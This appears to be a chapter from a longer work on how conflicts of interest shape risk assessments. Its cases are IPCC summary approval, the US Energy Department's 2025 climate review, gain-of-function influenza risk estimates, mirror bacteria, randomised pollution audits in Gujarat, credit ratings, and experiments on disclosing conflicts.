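Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but the IPCC's members are governments, including those of the largest emitters and fuel exporters. Each main report has long technical chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers, which most officials and journalists read instead of the chapters. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and then by governments alone. Governments then approve the summary line by line.

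According to the IPCC (2024), governments accept the chapters of its reports as a whole, as a comprehensive and balanced account of the subject, and scientists may afterwards change the chapters' substance only to keep them consistent with the summary. Delegates must, however, agree on every sentence of the summary by consensus, so one determined country can hold up a finding until the others accept weaker wording. Scientists in the room can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they have less power to keep a sentence that a government wants to delete.

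In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened it. The draft stated that solar and wind power were already cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. According to an article on ZNetwork, after Saudi Arabia objected, this became a statement that keeping "emission-intensive systems" may sometimes cost more than switching to low-emission ones. The new sentence is defensible, but it presents a current fact as only a possibility and no longer mentions solar, wind or fossil fuels.

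Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* reports that references to meat consumption disappeared from the summary and that language favouring carbon removal appeared. Part of this evidence comes from a writer who compared the final text with a draft leaked in 2021. The comparison alone can't show who made a change, because the scientists also revise their drafts.

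*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman et al., 2016) studied the revisions more systematically and found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53% in recent assessments. Summaries shrank mainly where a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. In 2014, for example, delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by national income and cut most of a passage on international cooperation, though the material stayed in the underlying report.

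Mach and colleagues also concluded that scientists keep decisive influence throughout. Several members of the team had helped run one of the IPCC's working groups, so they were assessing a process they had taken part in. Their word counts are easy to check but do not measure how much a statement was softened, since adding qualifications can make a sentence longer, as it did with the one about solar power.

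Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it commits governments to the science. De Pryck and Hulme (2022) write in *Governmental Approval* that approval gives member states ownership of the summaries. A government that has accepted every sentence will find it awkward to dispute them later in treaty talks. But approval doesn't always prevent later resistance. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

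Governments can influence an assessment before it is written, because they approve its outline. According to *Delays and Disagreements*, by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, some delegations pressed to weaken or remove scientific language they had previously accepted at the meeting where governments agreed on outlines for the next set of reports. Governments also put off deciding whether to convene experts on tipping points and other high-impact events. These events matter most in assessing a catastrophic risk, and their omission from a report would be harder to notice than weakened wording.

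Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but governments' approval of its findings has not been enough to make them fall.

### Whether scientists soften the findings themselves

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes, argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and critics may accuse them of alarmism if they predict too much harm. Scientists may therefore demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a mild one. This would make an assessment understate the risk even before any government edited it.

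The best example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because the scientists could not model it reliably. They disclosed this, but readers who saw only the range would have taken an uncertain contribution as zero, much as American war planners did with fire. In 2013, with better models, the IPCC raised the top of its range to 98 centimetres.

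The evidence that scientists are too cautious is weaker for temperature. In 1990 the IPCC projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the world has since warmed at closer to 0.2°C, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. The 18 outside projections that Supran and colleagues used for comparison show no strong tendency to underestimate warming either. Some errors have exaggerated the danger, such as the claim in the IPCC's 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC had to withdraw. The case that scientists are too cautious is therefore strongest where they leave out a process they can't yet calculate, and such processes often cause the worst outcomes.

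### The US Energy Department's 2025 review

In 2025 the US government commissioned a climate assessment from authors it chose. The assessment targeted the endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding imposed no limits, but Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* explains that the EPA could not limit emissions from vehicles and other sources without it.

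Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run an oil and gas services company, picked five authors known for disputing parts of mainstream climate science to write a review for his department: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that he did so shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the harm was probably smaller than most scientists believed. The department released their review on 29 July 2025, and the EPA cited it the same day in proposing to repeal the endangerment finding. According to Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco*, the public had not known until then that the group existed.

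Wright wrote in the foreword that he had not controlled the authors' conclusions. That may well be true, because he could predict the general direction of those conclusions from what the authors had already published, and they could be entirely sincere. Dissenters can find mistakes that a consensus overlooks, but dissent works as a check when the other side can answer before anyone acts on it. The department invited public comments on the review, but the EPA used it at once.

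More than 85 climate scientists responded within about five weeks with a critique of over 400 pages. It alleged that the five authors had used evidence selectively and misrepresented other people's research. In September 2025 the National Academies published their own assessment. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that the Academies found the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. The Academies paid for this study themselves, unlike their review of nuclear war.

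The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the Department of Energy's climate working group in August 2025. They relied on a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and include balanced viewpoints, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The department disbanded the group. Government lawyers later stopped contesting the claim that the department had broken transparency law, and Judge William Young ordered it to hand over the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

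On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the department had broken the law in setting it up. A New York Times article by Friedman reports that the department did not deny failing to hold open meetings or to include a balance of views. The ruling dealt with how the department had run the group, not whether the five authors were right about the climate.

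Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, arguing in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. It did not adopt the scientific argument it had proposed, and E&E News found a footnote in which the agency said it would not rely on the Energy Department's group. The outside criticism and the lawsuit may have persuaded the EPA to drop the group's review.

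The EPA kept one judgement about risk in the final rule, arguing that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. In 2009 it had estimated that these vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and said that each contributor must do its part. If every source of that size could claim that its own share made no difference, nobody would have to cut emissions, which is close to what Ulrich Beck meant by "organised irresponsibility".

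States, cities and campaign groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, in a case the Climate Litigation Database tracks as *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. On 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the repeal during the case, or to pause the case so that the EPA could consider requests to reconsider. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The court has not yet ruled on whether the repeal is lawful. In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and proposed to find that it had no authority over their greenhouse gases either.

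### Disclosure, authorship and wording

These conflicts call for different remedies. ExxonMobil's scientists already made projections as good as anyone's, so they did not need better models or more independence. Outsiders needed the company's documents, which journalists did not discover until 38 years after the 1977 warning. A rule requiring companies to publish their internal risk estimates would have shortened that delay, though it might also have discouraged executives from asking their scientists for honest estimates.

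Publishing documents does less to correct a biased choice of authors. The Energy Department's review was public and its authors believed what they wrote, so there was no private estimate to expose. Outsiders needed a second assessment by people the department had not chosen, and they got one quickly because thousands of independent scientists study the climate.

When governments soften the IPCC's wording, the original evidence usually stays in the published chapters, where a careful reader can find it. Softened wording is therefore the easiest of the three distortions to correct, unless governments excluded the subject from the chapters when they approved the outline.

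## Biologists and funders assessing research on enhanced pathogens

Far fewer people understand research on dangerous pathogens than study the climate, and many of these pathogen experts depend on the same government agency for funding. Even so, biologists have sometimes been the first to warn about the dangers of their own work.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had postponed such an experiment himself, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to stop certain kinds of recombinant DNA work until they understood the danger. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide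 how to resume.

The participants ranked experiments by estimated risk. They agreed that riskier work needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and that a few experiments should not be attempted at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on their advice.

Berg and others remembered Asilomar as responsible self-restraint, because scientists in a competitive field had voluntarily given up time and possible discoveries before any accident had happened. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright thought it had also kept outsiders away. The organisers mostly invited people from the field and limited the agenda to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Preventing accidents was a technical problem that only biologists seemed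 qualified to solve, and the agency that funded them ran the guidelines. When Congress considered binding laws in 1977 and 1978, many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

Both accounts fit the facts. The scientists did stop, partly to show that they could govern themselves. Lawyers at the meeting had warned them that an accident could lead to lawsuits, which reportedly made strict rules easier to accept.

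The scientists initially overestimated the risk. No outbreak of the kind they feared is known to have occurred, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s as experiments gave reassuring results. This is a rare case in which people who stood to gain from a low estimate erred towards caution.

### The influenza experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately reported making forms of H5N1 avian influenza that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus seldom infected humans, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. The researchers wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses might be early signs of a pandemic, but critics feared that a laboratory accident could start one.

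The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first opposed publishing the experiments in full, then approved revised papers in 2012. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused the work for about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. People often call such experiments "gain-of-function" research, though the term also covers much harmless biology.

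### Three estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic

That December, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health security centre, published a risk estimate in support of the pause. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) starts with four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year) at American facilities handling dangerous pathogens. This gives a yearly chance of about 0.2% that someone in a laboratory becomes infected. In published models, the chance that one such infection would spread widely ranges from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year that an infection occurs and spreads widely.

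They then estimated the deaths by assuming that the new virus would infect 24 to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1 to 60% of those infected. With a world population of about 7 billion at the time, these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article mistakenly prints 2 million to 1.4 billion, and the understated low end weakens its own case. Its expected loss of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year is close to what the inputs imply.

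Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that this estimate ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate of fewer than one viral infection in 70,000 person-years and reduced the risk at each later step. The table follows his calculation, using the 60% chance of spread.

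| Step | Multiplied by | Chance per year after this step |
|---|---|---|
| One worker becomes infected | – | 1 in 70,000 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 0.1 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten workers in the laboratory | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| The infection spreads | 0.6 | 1 in 1.7 million |
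| Vaccine and drugs make the worker less infectious | 0.01 | 1 in 170 million |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | 1 in 17 billion |
| The virus spreads less easily than a pandemic strain | 0.5 | 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier therefore expected an infection to spread beyond the worker far less often than once every 33 billion years, and he called the risk negligible.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Only a factor of 14 comes from the starting rates, which differ because Fouchier left out the non-viral infections and counted ten workers per laboratory, while the average American laboratory in the data had about 34. He also reduced the risk tenfold for safer working practices and further for vaccination and antiviral drugs, which together account for another factor of about 140. The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from the last three rows of the table, nearly all of it from two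 reductions by a factor of 100 each.

Neither hundredfold reduction was based on measured outcomes of laboratory accidents. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) argued from clinical studies that vaccination and prompt treatment would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious. They called the tenfold reduction for safer practices arbitrary, though they agreed that some reduction was justified. They also thought Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many workers in the original data had already been vaccinated or promptly treated.

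His starting rate was uncertain too. If infections occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* laboratory-years is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3/2,044, or 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Counting everyone with permission to enter a laboratory as a full year of work also lowers the apparent rate. The in-house laboratories of NIH's infectious disease institute, which recorded hours actually worked, had about one infection per 100 full-time years.

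Fouchier's steps are also unlikely to be independent. He credited antiviral drugs and quarantine with together reducing the risk 500-fold, but both help only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, they could reduce the risk at most tenfold. This is the common-cause failure that Rasmussen's team had searched for in reactors. Fouchier had already argued that electronic monitoring made an unnoticed exposure unlikely. But Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also cited three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly thought it was harmless. Even the best-trained workers in that laboratory could not have protected the people who received the material.

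Fouchier had stronger grounds for objecting that the other side had applied an average to a specialised laboratory, and that the altered virus might be much less dangerous to people than to ferrets, though in 2011 he had described it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The second objection also weakens the case for his research. If, as Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed, only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets would be dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by a factor of just four, but health officials who used the experiments to identify threatening wild viruses would be wrong three times out of four.

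### The assessment that NIH commissioned

In March 2015 NIH awarded Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, a $1.1 million contract for an independent assessment. The draft published that December ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. It covered accidents, attacks on laboratories, misuse of published findings, and the benefits of the research, as Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) explains.

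NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two of the firm's analysts, explain that too much data was missing, so they mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. They found that human error contributed most of the risk, but they had to take many error rates from nuclear power and aerospace because hardly anybody had measured them in biological laboratories. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

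The draft did include a rough absolute figure. The analysts knew of no infections over twenty years in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal influenza. They assumed three had gone unrecorded, and calculated that the 100 laboratories together could cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, the critic Klotz (2015) used the firm's numbers to calculate the risk from avian influenza altered to spread through the air.

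| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Klotz, from Gryphon's numbers | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| The infection spreads widely | 5 to 60% | 0.4% | 0.00025 to 0.003% |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

If the virus infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected, about 90 million people would die. At Klotz's middle figure, the expected loss would be about 16 lives per laboratory-year. Klotz pointed out that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. He also thought his middle figure was about fifty times too low, because Gryphon had required a local outbreak as a separate step before a pandemic.

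No known pandemic has come from these experiments, but as with the colliders, the record is too short to test the estimates well. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled viruses from about 1950, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier answered that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories had much weaker containment then.

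### What the assessors stood to gain or lose

Fouchier was assessing research that his career depended on, and a high estimate of the risk could have ended the work. He disclosed funding from NIH's infectious disease institute and the European Union, and a patent on a related technique. He also knew the laboratory better than any of his critics, and his account of its precautions was useful evidence even if the numbers he assigned to them were guesses.

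Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such laboratory to lose. They wrote that people without a clear personal stake should direct the assessment, and they left impartial assessors to judge the value of Fouchier's precautions. But they had already taken a side. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good* reports that in January 2015 Lipsitch called for an end to research on potential pandemic pathogens. Inglesby's centre existed to study biological threats, so a serious threat made its work more important. By then, both men's reputations were tied to the argument that the experiments were too dangerous. Klotz, who wanted a ban, worked for an arms control group.

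NIH was Gryphon's main client for the study, and a consulting firm may hope for more government contracts. Ritterson and Casagrande later urged the government to spend about $5 million a year on biosafety research, a field in which their firm had expertise. But they were right that data were missing, as the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier had just shown.

### A funder that commissions its own review

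NIH's infectious disease institute had funded Fouchier's experiments, NIH officials ran the advisory board's meetings, and NIH's Office of Science Policy hired Gryphon to conduct the assessment. The board advised on its design, according to NSABB (2016), and NIH used that advice in overseeing Gryphon. A finding that the experiments had been unacceptably dangerous would have embarrassed NIH, because it had paid for them.

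In its assessment for NIH, Gryphon concluded that an influenza virus as transmissible as a pandemic strain and with a fatality rate of 5% or more would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. The board published the draft and invited critics from both sides to discuss it in public.

The critics objected more to the comparisons and the choice of interviewees. Minutes of NSABB's January 2016 meeting (NSABB 2016) record that Gryphon's summary compared altered pandemic strains with the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Inglesby said that this virus should not set the threshold for acceptable risk. Fouchier complained that the assessment ignored his laboratory's extra precautions. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, asked whether Gryphon had spoken to scientists who avoided gain-of-function work altogether. One of the analysts replied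 that all of the interviewees did some of it, and that few scientists who avoided it had responded to requests. Inglesby thought the benefits section mainly reflected the opinions of the research's supporters.

The agency's influence may have mattered most before anyone hired Gryphon. The United States had no comprehensive national record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and Ritterson and Casagrande found little federal spending on research into how such accidents happen. The infectious disease institute alone had a budget of $4.7 billion in 2016. The funders of the research had not paid for the data that could show how risky it was. That gap was not necessarily deliberate, since universities also feared that reporting accidents would make them look unsafe. Airlines had faced a similar problem, and after a crash in 1974 the US aviation authorities set up a no-fault system for reporting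 even minor mistakes.

### US policy since the funding pause

Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 projects affected by the 2014 pause, out of more than 250 that NIH was funding on influenza and coronaviruses, and officials soon exempted some of the 18. In 2016 the advisory board recommended extra review for a small group of experiments that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. It also recommended a database of accidents and near misses, but the White House left the database out of its January 2017 guidance.

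NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced a new review. A group of officials would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. But NIH chose which proposals to send to the group, and HHS did not publish the reviewers' names. By early 2023 the group had reviewed only three projects.

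The COVID-19 pandemic made this procedure politically controversial. NIH had funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, and NIH staff had decided that the rules on enhanced pathogens did not cover the work. The viruses described in those experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it, and the origin of the pandemic remains disputed. But the case showed that whether the rules applied depended heavily on how the funder itself interpreted a definition.

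In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy covering all federal funders and more pathogens. Scientists and their universities would identify risky projects, and federal agencies would then review the most dangerous. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. His executive order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and ended it for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

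Trump's order took the decision to pause away from the scientists and their funder, but the White House was not neutral either. A few weeks earlier, it had published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. After the order, NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including tuberculosis work that some researchers thought had little to do with pandemics. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy, so the pause lasted longer than the 120 days.

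In *High Risk Research* (2026), the GAO, Congress's audit office, called on HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces these risks. The auditors found that the experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but they found no broad agreement on how much the experiments had contributed directly to vaccines. Fouchier had relied on such public health benefits when he argued in 2015 for restarting the work.

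### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, hoped eventually to build a whole mirror bacterium. Adamala had a US government grant to work towards a mirror cell.

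In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The group thought building one was probably at least a decade away, and asked funders not to support attempts to do so unless there was strong evidence that mirror life would be safe.

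As at Asilomar, scientists warned of the danger before outsiders knew of it, but this time they proposed stopping rather than continuing under rules. Adamala gave up one of her own research goals, so her conclusion went against her interest as a researcher, although a prominent warning can also bring attention and funding. Most of the others made only a limited sacrifice, because the goal was distant and the proposal allowed work on mirror-image molecules to continue. No experiment can safely test the central claim, and some chemists objected that the danger was speculative and that restrictions could spread to useful drug research.

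The proposal gained support during 2025. Scientists discussed it in February at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later in the year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. It was harder to agree on where research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce large mirror-image molecules, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a living mirror cell. At the end of 2025 no country had a law specifically against building a mirror cell, and restraint by scientists and funders was still voluntary.

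## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

NIH chose and paid the consultants who assessed its pathogen research. It is hard to tell how much this affected their conclusions, because nobody ran the same assessment under a different arrangement. Economists have made that comparison for factory pollution in a randomised trial. The trial is the best available evidence on whether assessments become more accurate when assessors no longer depend on the institutions they assess.

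### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some auditors reportedly charged as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so it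 barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the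 auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

### How the researchers caught false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' own findings.

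The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required, the colleges would have found the same cluster. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just inside the limit cost less than measuring.

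| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, from repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors working under it still reported too many plants as just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

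The trial can't show which change mattered most, because plants in the new system received them all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without it.

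### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, excluding those in a separate trial of extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

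Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from accurate audits. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

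The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. Part of it comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers considered the high readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the team's research network, J-PAL, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, a combined figure that leaves out the weak result for air.

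The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since they had helped design the reform they were testing. One of them, Hardik Shah, was an administrator at the board. Random assignment and measurements by outside colleges gave them less room to favour the reform than an ordinary evaluation would have.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

In 2015 the board extended random assignment and fixed fees across the state, using software to pick auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had still not introduced repeat measurements on site, which its leaders had approved in 2012. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, suggests that the delay may be due to a lack of money or staff, or to the influence of existing auditors. Without those measurements, auditors have much less reason to refuse bribes, so the trial doesn't show that the state-wide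 system works as well as the one it tested. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but still let plants certify their own compliance.

India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. The rules bar auditors from projects in which they have financial or professional links and, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), assign them at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits. In January 2026 the government allowed registered private auditors to inspect plants and verify their compliance. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that environmentalists worry this could give industry free rein.

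### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default, so it is more like an estimate of catastrophic risk than a pollution reading is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many top-rated securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

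The ratings might have been too high because the agencies misjudged the housing market. A study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which Duflo and colleagues summarise, helps to separate honest error from the influence of the fee. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies issuing the debt and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. An honest disagreement about method should not depend on how valuable a client is to the agency, although valuable clients may also differ in ways that are hard to rate.

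Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one rating agency's assessments of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that bundle many loans together. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore already employed people with better estimates, as Exxon did with climate change.

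Issuers generally still choose and pay the rating agencies, despite later reforms. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their work upfront, so their income depended less on giving the rating a bank wanted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services agencies could sell to companies they rated. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but the final Act ordered a study instead.

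### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Investors knew before 2008 that issuers paid for ratings, but knowing this did not protect them. Yet virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure of conflicts of interest in an experiment with jars of coins. One volunteer, the estimator, saw a jar briefly and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar more closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters told some of their estimators about this incentive.

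Advisers who profited when estimators guessed high suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when the estimators knew about this incentive. The estimators did not reduce the suggested values enough to make up for the exaggeration, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

The experimenters suggest a strategic reason and a moral reason for the extra exaggeration. The strategic reason is that an adviser may raise her estimate to offset the discount she expects from a warned listener. Suppose a jar holds $20 and she would normally suggest $25. If she expects the listener to subtract $5, she may suggest $30 instead. If he subtracts only $3, he ends up at $27, further from the truth than if he had heard no warning and believed the original $25. The moral reason is that an adviser who has admitted her interest may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has had fair warning.

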